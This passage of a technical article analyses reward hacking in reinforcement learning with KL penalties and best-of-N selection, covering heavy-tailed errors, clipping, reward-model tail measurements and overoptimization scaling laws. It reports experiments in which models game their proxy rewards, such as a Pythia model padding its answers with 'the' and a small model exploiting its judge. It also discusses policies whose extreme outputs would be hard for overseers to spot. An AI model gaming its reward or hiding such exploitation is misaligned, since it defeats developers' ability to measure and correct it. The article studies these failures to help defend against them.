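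In the same example, suppose a policy may use 10 nats to raise V and to produce errors above a million. It can produce such errors about a quarter of the time, and one more nat used on them adds about 37,000 to the proxy. A nat used on V adds only 1/λ, so the policy stops raising V when λ is about 0.00003. Using all 10 nats on V would have raised it by 4.47. A fixed β always subtracts β units of proxy reward per nat, but under a cap, using a nat to raise true utility means giving up the error that nat could have produced.

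Some training methods set a target for the KL divergence, which acts much like a cap. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the controller used in the first work to apply this kind of training to language models. It raises β by up to 2% per update when the divergence is above the target and lowers β when it is below. In the example, holding the divergence at 10 nats would require a β of about 37,000, and true utility would barely increase.

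Kwa and colleagues mention another objective that fails, which subtracts the divergence from a bounded function of the average reward. Extreme errors can bring that function close to its upper limit with almost no divergence, so every near-optimal policy has a divergence near zero and therefore true utility near or below the base value.

Developers have partly moved away from all of these. According to Lambert, many now use a small fixed β, and several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty, so they lack the safeguard that the theorem is about.

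### Would training find these policies?

The theorems prove that policies with enormous proxy reward and little divergence exist, but reinforcement learning learns from outputs the model produces, so training has to find the extreme outputs first. With the power law above, the largest reward in a million samples from the base policy would typically be about 100, and in a billion samples about 1,000. Training that relied on finding such outputs by chance couldn't use errors above a million, and would require the divergences of 0.15 to 1.1 nats in the first two rows of the table instead of the near-zero ones below.

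Training can reach a much higher proxy reward if the error rises gradually along a path of likely outputs. Kwa and colleagues built such a case with Pythia 1B, a small language model. They treated a reward model's output as true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in the answer. They set a target KL divergence of 0.5 nats and didn't clip the rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat more "the"s than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

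This experiment shows that ordinary training can find extreme errors despite a controlled KL penalty. But the error was chosen to reward each extra step toward the extreme, and the outcome depended on the training settings. The resulting model also misbehaved openly, whereas the policies in the proof of Theorem 1 act normally nearly all the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* considers the hidden kind more worrying, because people who only watch the outputs would find it difficult to tell such a policy from the base model. The post originally said "impossible". A commenter objected that a policy can normally learn to produce extreme outputs only if some of them occur during training, where their huge rewards would be obvious outliers. Kwa accepted this and changed the word, but remained concerned about future training methods that optimize better or are too opaque for people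 to inspect the rewards. The commenter seems right about current methods, since the training program computes a reward for every sampled output and can record it, so an alarm for extreme rewards would work in the cases where the KL penalty fails.

### Finite text, bounded rewards and clipping

Strictly speaking, the theorems don't apply to real language models. A model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

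How large is large enough depends on β. Suppose a text has probability q under the base policy and a proxy reward r above the average, while other rewards vary little. By exponential tilting, the optimal policy multiplies the text's odds by exp(r/β). The text therefore takes over when

r > β · ln(1/q).

The right side is β times the text's log-improbability in nats. For example, a text of 100 tokens, each with a 1% chance under the base policy, has a log-improbability of about 460 nats. At β = 0.05, its reward must be about 23 above average. If the reward is 22 above average, the optimal policy writes the text about once in a billion answers, and at 24 it writes almost nothing else. At β = 1, the reward would have to be about 460 above average.

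The same rule applies to a group of texts if q is their total probability. A reward is heavy-tailed if, at every β, sufficiently extreme outputs satisfy the rule. With finite text, a developer can always choose a β large enough that no output satisfies it, but that β may be too large to permit any useful training. A cap on the divergence instead limits how often the policy can write the text. Under a cap of 10 nats, the policy could produce the text with a log-improbability of 460 nats in about 2% of its answers, regardless of its reward.

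Bounding the reward also removes the strict result, but not every bounded reward is safe. An error confined to a range of length L can lower true utility by at most the smaller of L and L²/(8β), the bound from the previous section. If L is 1,000 and β is 1, neither limit rules out a serious loss. For example, suppose one output in 1,000 has an error of 1,000 and a true utility of −980, while both are 0 for all other outputs. The bad output's proxy reward is 20, which is enough for the optimal policy to produce almost nothing else, so average true utility falls from about −1 to about −980.

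Clipping replaces every reward above some level B with B. Kwa and colleagues say that it would have prevented the result of their Pythia experiment, and more generally that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. How well clipping works depends on B. All outputs with U of at least B get the same reward, so as β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the base policy restricted to those outputs. This is the same as accepting any output above the threshold B. In the earlier example with normal utility and power-law errors, clipping at 3 and then optimizing hard would raise true utility by 1.28, but clipping at 100 would raise it by only 0.03. To choose B well, a developer needs to know roughly where large rewards start to indicate error rather than quality.

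Clipping can also add a new error to the reward while removing another, because it discards information when true utility itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Clipping may do little harm in other settings. Kwa and colleagues cite research on Atari games in which the reward is the change in score, clipped to between −1 and 1.

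*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts heavy tails mainly where rewards depend on events in the world. An agent rewarded for wealth could gain from a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, and a person or model rating on an unlimited scale might be tricked into giving an enormous rating. Capping the scale would prevent enormous ratings and lose little, because no honest rating needs to be that large. Some very large gains in wealth are real, so the developer would need a way to tell them from errors, or a penalty that limits how much more likely any single output can become.

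## Are the errors of real reward models light-tailed and independent of true utility?

The strongest guarantee for a KL penalty requires errors that are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Only measurement can show whether a particular reward model has such errors. So far the tails have looked light, but true reward still falls in many experiments, which suggests the errors are not independent.

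### Tail measurements from 2024

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on the language model Pythia, and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy than sampling tokens at random.

They looked for heavy tails by comparing the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and by computing the *Hill estimator*, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the next largest value. If the probability of exceeding x falls as x⁻ᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k. If it never settles, there is no evidence of a power law.

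Pythia's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts both looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimate didn't stabilize for Llama's texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the highest rewards, which would correspond to a tail of x⁻⁵, but it fluctuated for lower ones. The Hill estimator is awkward to use on reward models because it depends on the ratios between rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes those ratios, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

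Sampling can't reveal rewards that are too rare to appear in the sample. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a text to raise Starling's reward. The best text it found scored about 2.57 above Llama's average, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a divergence of

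0.01 × (1339.70 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average reward is only about 0.026 higher. (The printed formulas have the wrong sign in front of 1339.70 and apparently also on Llama's average reward, but both results are right once the signs are corrected.) If rewards are normal, a policy that accepts only the top-scoring outputs could use the same 13.35 nats to raise the average by almost five standard deviations.

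By the rule from the previous section, a text dominates the optimal policy when its extra reward exceeds β times its negative log-probability. This text would do so only if β were below about 0.002. At β = 0.05, its reward would have to be about 67 above average.

That is good evidence against extreme hacks of this kind, but the search was for high reward, regardless of how improbable the text was. A text with half the extra reward and a tenth of the log-improbability would be a more efficient hack. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they can't rule out heavier tails.

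### What light-tailed rewards imply about errors

These measurements are of the proxy U, but the theorems are about the error X = U − V. For X to exceed 2t, either U must exceed t or V must be below −t, so

P(X > 2t) ≤ P(U > t) + P(V < −t).

If the proxy has a light upper tail, the error therefore cannot have a heavy upper tail unless true utility has a heavy lower tail. This exception disappears if the error and true utility are independent, because a heavy upper tail in the error would then give the proxy one too.

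Kwa and colleagues mention that heavy tails in V and X could cancel out, but consider this unlikely in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take the possibility more seriously and suggest that scores on a fixed test may have light tails while the real consequences of deploying an algorithm do not. The positive tail of the error is then essentially the negative tail of true utility. For example, a rating from 0 to 10 can't show how much worse a disastrous piece of advice is than a useless one. Measuring the ratings more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because they don't record how severe the harm is.

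### Newer reward models and the limits of tail estimates

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model scored a small Llama model's work on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In nine examples, the rewards as a whole were skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% closely followed a normal curve.

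This agrees with the older results, but the top fifth is not very extreme. A policy that uses 10 nats of divergence to accept only the best outputs accepts one in 22,000. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top share δ of outputs has little effect on best-of-N selection until N is about 1/δ. A flaw in only the top 0.01% changes the result of choosing among 32 answers by at most 0.3% of the range of true reward, so a test with 32 answers would almost certainly miss it.

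*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of tail shape can produce false positives. It describes a standard method that fits a parameter ξ to the values above a high threshold. A positive ξ means a power-law tail of x^(−1/ξ), zero means a tail like the exponential's, and a negative value means an upper limit. With n values above the threshold, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n. The top 1% of Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 texts is 160 values, so the standard error is about 0.08 when ξ is zero, which is too large to distinguish an exponential tail from a power law of x⁻¹⁰ (ξ = 0.1).

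Even a perfect estimate of ξ couldn't prove that a tail is light in the mathematical sense, because the lognormal distribution has a ξ of zero and its tail still shrinks more slowly than any exponential. These measurements do show that very large rewards are rare enough not to dominate at ordinary settings of β.

### True reward falls anyway

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes during prolonged optimization. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model produced 100,000 labels by comparing pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement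 learning or best-of-n selection.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

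Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, and the peak is very sensitive to β. Raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves the peak from a divergence of about 7 nats to about 55. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The effect of data didn't follow a clean formula, and Aouad and colleagues later tried to fill this gap with a limit on the gain from a given number of comparisons.

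The size of the optimized language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so a divergence that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, whatever its strength, had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping sooner. At a given divergence from the base policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

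Their formula also predicts the gain from retraining the reward model during optimization. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by βd ln k. Retraining reduces the part of the loss that grows with distance, but it doesn't change α.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these preferences with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula.

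These experiments compare one model's scores with another's. They leave out any difference between the gold model and what people want, so they may understate the problem. The proxies in the main experiment were also small by current standards.

### Why researchers suspect dependence

Gao and colleagues prove that if the error were independent of true utility and both were normal, a higher proxy reward would always mean a higher expected true utility. They prove a similar result for errors confined to a narrow range, and conclude that independent noise of this kind can't explain the fall. They think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and in those new answers, features that used to indicate quality no longer do.

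Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and true utility are dependent, because the rewards they measured look light-tailed, and light tails with independence should prevent overoptimization. They suggest that answers with high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used might have heavier tails than open ones.

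Heavy tails alone can explain only some of these falls. As an earlier section explained, if errors are independent, the true utility of a KL-penalized optimum never falls as the penalty weakens. In best-of-n selection, heavy-tailed independent errors can make true utility fall from its peak, but never below the base policy's average, so a drop below that average means the errors aren't independent.

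Dependence between the error and the true reward can produce the whole curve even when the error is light-tailed. Suppose a reward model rewards only length. Let z be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average, with a standard normal distribution under the base policy. The proxy reward is z, but the true reward is z − z²/8, because extra length helps up to a point and then becomes padding. The error is z²/8, which is light-tailed.

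Under the base policy, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.98. Answers long enough for more length to be harmful, with z above 4, occur about once in 32,000. Tilting by exp(λz) raises the average z to λ at a divergence of λ²/2, so the true reward gains

λ − λ²/8 = d(1.41 − 0.25d).

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula. The gain peaks at 2 when the divergence is 8 nats, returns to zero at 32 nats, and then becomes negative. A developer who measured only the tails or the correlation would not foresee this decline.

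El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which feedback makes the error depend on true utility. They simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever it has already shown. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimates this drift, but its correlation with the true goal is 0.8. The version with the highest measured score gets 986 on the true goal, while the best version gets 56,539.

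### Errors that are right on average

In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true utility, which would be a natural way to relax independence. True utility V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every V. A developer accepts any output with V + X above a threshold t and then raises t.

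For large t, almost every accepted output has V between −1 and 1, because a large error with a standard deviation of 2 is far more common than an equally large V. Average true utility then approaches 1, not 0 as the footnote says, because an output with a higher V needs a smaller error to pass. At high thresholds, each increase of 0.1 in V multiplies the chance of passing by about exp(t/40), which grows without limit as t rises, so the accepted outputs concentrate near V = 1. The average is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100. The example still shows that dependence between error and true utility can keep average true utility bounded when it would grow without limit under independence.

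Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal errors with mean zero whose spread depends on true utility. If true utility is bounded and the spread is greatest at a single value of it, the true utility of the output chosen by best-of-N approaches that value as N grows. In the footnote's example, the spread is the same from −1 to 1, so true utility approaches the highest value, 1. If the spread is greatest for bad outputs, best-of-N ends up worse than choosing at random.

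At high enough scores, a difference in error spread always outweighs a difference in true utility. Reaching a high score s from true utility v requires an error of s − v, whose negative log-probability is about (s − v)²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread of the errors. Increasing v reduces this by an amount that grows like s, while increasing σ reduces it by an amount that grows like s².

Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to N = 512 outputs. True utility clearly declined in four of the six cases where the spread was greater for worse outputs, and in one of those four the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. In all six cases where the spread was greater for better outputs, true utility was highest at N = 512.

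Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of answers n and then falls toward zero. The best right answer and the best wrong answer have roughly equal scores at

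n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which no one would ever reach. The formula gives only the scale of the turning point and doesn't account for how many answers are right to begin with.

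Tests of reward models often measure how frequently a right answer outscores a wrong one. Yano and colleagues show that this frequency determines only whether sampling a second answer helps. Performance at large n depends on the highest scores that right and wrong answers each receive, which such tests hardly measure.

### How common the problem is in best-of-N

Gui and colleagues also looked for declines with real reward models. One test used public data on mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in coding.

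In a second test, Gui and colleagues used four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem. True reward never clearly declined when the reward model received both the question and the answer. It clearly declined only when a reward model received the answers alone. With that model, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. When the model also received a masked question, there was no significant decline.

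These results suggest that best-of-N with a few hundred answers is usually safe on such tasks. But choosing the best of 256 answers moves the policy only about 4.5 nats from the base policy, and reinforcement learning can move it much further.

### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies what can happen when a developer accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold.

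- **No Goodhart:** average true utility approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays positively correlated with it among the accepted outputs.
- **Benign:** average true utility approaches its maximum, but the correlation goes to zero.
- **Weak:** average true utility stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** average true utility approaches its minimum.

The table applies these definitions to results from both papers. The errors are independent of true utility except in the last row.

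| True utility | Error | Average true utility at very high thresholds | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Grows without limit | None |
| Normal | Normal | Grows without limit | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then returns to 0.5 | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when utility is low | Falls to 0, its minimum | Strong |

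El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the words differently and call the fourth case strong, because the correlation between proxy reward and true utility becomes negative among accepted outputs. An output with low true utility needs a larger error to be accepted, and power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. The accepted outputs with the highest proxy rewards therefore tend to have slightly lower true utility. Average true utility falls from its peak, but only back to the level of unselected outputs.

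Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal case to dependent errors. Let a be the variance of true utility, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, and assume that a is greater than b. Average true utility among outputs above the threshold m then grows like

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

and the correlation between the proxy and true utility shrinks like 1/m. The proxy becomes less informative among the accepted outputs, but true utility still grows without limit.

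Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the type of outcome when both quantities are light-tailed. This holds for their jointly normal case, but the length example shows that it doesn't hold for light tails in general. Jointly normal quantities have a linear relationship, so raising the proxy either always helps or always hurts. True utility can rise and then fall only if the relationship is nonlinear. Assuming that a is greater than b ensures that raising the proxy helps, because a + c must then be positive. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true utility falls steadily, but this proxy is negatively correlated with true utility from the start.

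The strong case in the last row combines a heavy tail with dependence. True utility G is exponential with mean 1. The error is at least η, and the chance that it exceeds x is (η/x)^(b−1), where b now sets the shape of the tail. Large errors are more likely when G is low. Among outputs with an error above m, G is still exponential, but its mean is (η/m)^(b−1), which falls to zero as m grows. With η = 1 and m = 100, this mean is about 0.0001 when b is 3 and 0.000001 when b is 4.

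A larger b means a lighter tail, so Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that true utility falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. But fewer outputs pass a threshold of 100 when the tail is lighter. The share of outputs that pass and their average true utility are both about (η/m)^(b−1). Accepting the top one in a million therefore gives an average true utility of about one millionth, whatever b is. At a given level of selectivity, the damage comes from the relationship between error and utility rather than the heaviness of the tail.

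More generally, thresholds and best-of-N depend only on how the proxy ranks outputs, as Gui and colleagues emphasize. A developer could squeeze any proxy into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking, and selection would pick the same outputs. In the last row of the table, the error could then never exceed 1, but true utility would fall just as far. The tails of the scores matter for a KL penalty, which weighs the size of rewards against divergence. For best-of-N, they are informative only with a further assumption, such as independence.

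El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which true utility has no lower limit. At every level of true utility, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its tail is heavier where true utility is lower. As the threshold rises, average true utility goes to minus infinity.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the results of these two papers to argue that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. It argues that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a lighter tail than true utility, which is unlikely when a proxy leaves so much out. It adds that nobody can check this condition, because nobody can write down the true goal.

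As the argument says, good behaviour so far doesn't guarantee good behaviour under stronger optimization. But a proxy that leaves a lot out need not have heavy-tailed errors, and the normal case shows that optimization can raise true utility even when the errors' tail isn't lighter than true utility's. When errors are independent of true utility, even much heavier tails only bring it back to its starting average, so lasting harm requires dependence. Developers can look for harmful dependence by having people evaluate some of the outputs that score highest on the proxy, even if nobody can write down the true goal.

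### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many developers now train language models with rewards based on a check of whether an answer is correct, made by either a fixed rule or another language model acting as a judge. Such a reward is 1 or 0, or a sum of a few such terms, so it can't have a heavy tail.

Models still hack these rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer. During ordinary training, the true reward collapsed as the language model learned to exploit the judge. In other experiments, a fixed rule gave credit for both the right answer and the right format, and the model focused too much on the format.

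A pass-or-fail reward can't have errors that are independent of true utility unless it has no errors at all. Its errors can only be too low for a correct answer, whose true utility is 1, and too high for a wrong answer, whose true utility is 0. The theorems that assume independence therefore can't apply to an imperfect checker.

Exponential tilting can't explain the collapse either. Suppose that on some problem, 20% of the base model's answers are correct and pass, 1% are wrong but pass, and the rest are wrong and fail. Tilting keeps the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those that pass at 20 to 1, so accuracy rises from 20% toward 95% as optimization gets stronger.

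But a policy that always gives the wrong passing answer also earns the maximum reward. Its divergence from the base policy is about 4.6 nats, compared with about 1.6 for the policy that tilting approaches, so even a small KL penalty favours the better policy. Without a penalty, both policies earn the same reward, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Training could plausibly lead to the worse policy because a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, while correct answers require solving each one. Since all problems share the same network, training can spread the trick more quickly.

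Heavy tails can explain how a KL penalty fails when rewards have no practical upper limit, but not the collapse in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, where the proxy could not take extreme values.

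## Is a reward model with a small average error safe to optimize?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average performance on a sample of outputs. The average error can be small even when the error on a rare output is large, and optimization may make that output common.

### One wrong value among many states

The test by Cross and colleagues, described in the introduction, accepts any proxy that disagrees with human values on at most a fixed share of the possible states. Their framework has finitely many states, each with a value between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best).

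Here, an optimizer is any procedure that starts from a distribution covering all states, never lowers the expected proxy value as its strength grows, and in the limit puts all its probability where the proxy is near its maximum. Exponential tilting is one example. A proxy is *catastrophic* if every optimizer ends up at the lowest human value, whatever distribution it starts from.

If states differ in their value to humans and none is worth 1, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic (Theorem 4.1). If the proxy assigns the worst state a value of 1 and is correct about every other state, the worst state is its only maximum.

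The railway proxy from the introduction, which rates the crash at 1, has an average error of 0.25. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings. If a proxy gives the wrong value for only one of them, its average error is at most one in a million, but its optimum may still be a crash.

Perfect states, those worth 1, offer some protection. By Theorem 4.2, if there are k of them and human values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least k + 1 states. Suppose people rated the best railway setting at 1 instead of 0.9. A proxy that rated both this setting and the crash at 1 would not be catastrophic, because some optimizers would choose the good setting. But an optimizer that split ties evenly would still crash the trains half the time.

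### A thin spike

The continuous framework replaces the list of states with a cube of any dimension. Value functions on the cube are continuous and reach both 0 and 1. Researchers draw test states from a probability density of their choice, and a proxy passes if the probability that it is wrong by more than a tolerance α is below some limit. Theorem 5.1 states that every true value function has a catastrophic proxy that passes, however small the tolerance and the limit are.

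The proof builds the proxy in three steps.

1. Trim the true values slightly at both ends, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99, so that the best states no longer reach 1.
2. Add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at one of the worst states. This is now the proxy's only maximum.
3. Add a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, because the framework requires every value function to reach 0.

The error can exceed the tolerance only in the spike and the dip, so narrowing both makes the probability of a larger error as small as the test requires.

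Suppose the states are the points from 0 to 1 and the true value of x is |2x − 1|, so the midpoint is the worst state and the two ends are the best. A proxy changes these values by at most 0.01, except for a spike 0.002 wide at x = 0.5 and a dip of the same width at x = 0.25. Its average error over uniformly sampled states is only about 0.0016, but it gives its highest value to x = 0.5, the worst state.

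The theorem assumes that states are sampled from a density, so no single state has positive probability. If there is one worst state and the researchers test it, no proxy that passes can be fully catastrophic. But a proxy with a spike just beside that state can still bring the true value arbitrarily close to 0, and the researchers would need to know which state is worst to test it.

Cross and colleagues describe their spike as "not particularly natural". They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely the exceptions are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They suggest a distribution that favours simple functions. But how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it, so this distribution can't be used to make the estimate without a further assumption about training.

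### When a small average error limits the loss

An average error always refers to some distribution of outputs, and optimization changes that distribution. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect for rewards between 0 and 1. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. Their Lemma 5 states that the proxy misjudges a policy's average true reward by at most

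C · e, where C = √(average of w²).

Here w is the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data, and the average is over the training data. The coefficient C is 1 if the policy matches the data and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that are rare in the data. The result follows from writing the policy's average error as the average of w times the error over the training data, then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

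For example, a policy that produces only the top 1% of outputs has a C of 10, so if e is 0.01, the proxy overrates the policy by at most 0.1. A policy that produces only the top 0.01% has a C of 100, and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound can't be improved in general. If the error is 1 on that top 0.01% and zero elsewhere, e is 0.01 and the proxy overrates the policy by 1.

The policy that maximizes the proxy may earn less true reward than the best policy. This gap is at most the amount by which the proxy overrates the first policy plus the amount by which it underrates the second. Limiting these two errors therefore limits the gap, so the training data need to cover both policies.

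They also need to cover the prompts users send. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. If coding questions make up 0.1% of the training prompts but 10% of users' prompts, the prompt factor is about 3.3.

Best-of-N selection can make an output at most N times as likely. C is therefore at most √N, and choosing among 256 answers with e = 0.01 can mislead the developer by at most 0.16. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss can grow with √N. In its worst case, a misleading output has a probability of at least 3/N, so it appears among the N answers at least 95% of the time. The loss is then at least about 0.17 · √N · e, or 0.027 for 256 answers at the same e.

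KL divergence doesn't control C in the same way. Suppose one policy shifts a normally distributed feature of its answers by 1.4 standard deviations, and another produces a one-in-a-million output 9.5% of the time. Both have a KL divergence of about 1 nat from the base policy, but C is about 2.7 for the first and 95 for the second. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization when a developer trains only on a fixed set of preferences.

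### How common a KL limit lets a rare output become

A KL limit does restrict how often a policy can produce any rare kind of output. Let q be the probability of that kind under the base policy and p its probability under the new one. Sorting outputs into two groups, this kind and everything else, can't increase the divergence. A policy within d nats of the base therefore satisfies

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ d.

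Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use this step and one more to get a simple bound. The terms p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) are never below −ln 2, and the term containing 1 − q is never negative once they are separated out. This leaves p ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ d, so

p ≤ (d + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

The table below gives the limits for an output with a base probability of one in a million. The last column gives the exact solutions to the original inequality.

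| KL limit (nats) | Simple bound on p | Largest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |

The simple bound is loose for very small limits, where the ln 2 term dominates. For larger limits, the share grows roughly in proportion to the nats allowed and depends only logarithmically on the output's rarity. At 1 nat, an output a million times rarer could still make up about 4.3% of answers.

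If true utility lies between 0 and 1, a spike with a base probability of one in a million can therefore reduce expected utility by at most about 0.1 at a KL divergence of 1 nat. If utility has no lower limit, even a tiny probability of landing on the spike can be ruinous, as the section on heavy-tailed errors showed.

These are limits on what some policy could do, but an optimizer is unlikely to use a spike while it can still gain from outputs that really are good. In the one-dimensional world above, tilting a uniform distribution by the proxy gives these results.

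| β | Divergence (nats) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.0057 | 3.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.0012 | 7.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.0008 | 12 | 0.02 |

The proxy is only 0.01 higher at the spike than at the best states, so the optimizer first moves to the good states at the ends and moves to the spike only when β is very small. If the spike were a thousand times narrower, the optimizer would still move to it once β fell to about 0.0006. As β decreases, the proxy looks excellent over a wide range of values before true utility suddenly collapses.

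### What regularized training guarantees

The best policy under a KL penalty can't concentrate on rare outputs as much as an arbitrary policy with the same KL budget can. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, exponential tilting multiplies an output's probability by at most exp(1/β), so C is at most exp(1/(2β)). With e = 0.01 and β = 1, the proxy's estimate of the optimal policy's reward is off by at most about 0.016. At β = 0.1 the bound is about 1.5, which is too large to guarantee anything.

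Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a similar guarantee for the whole training procedure. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the policy that maximizes penalized learned reward is at most 2R/β nats from the base policy. Its penalized true reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times a coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs. The coefficient is the largest factor by which any policy within 2R/β nats can raise the probability of an output. They warn that it can be exponentially large, so a small error and a finite divergence don't guarantee a good policy by themselves.

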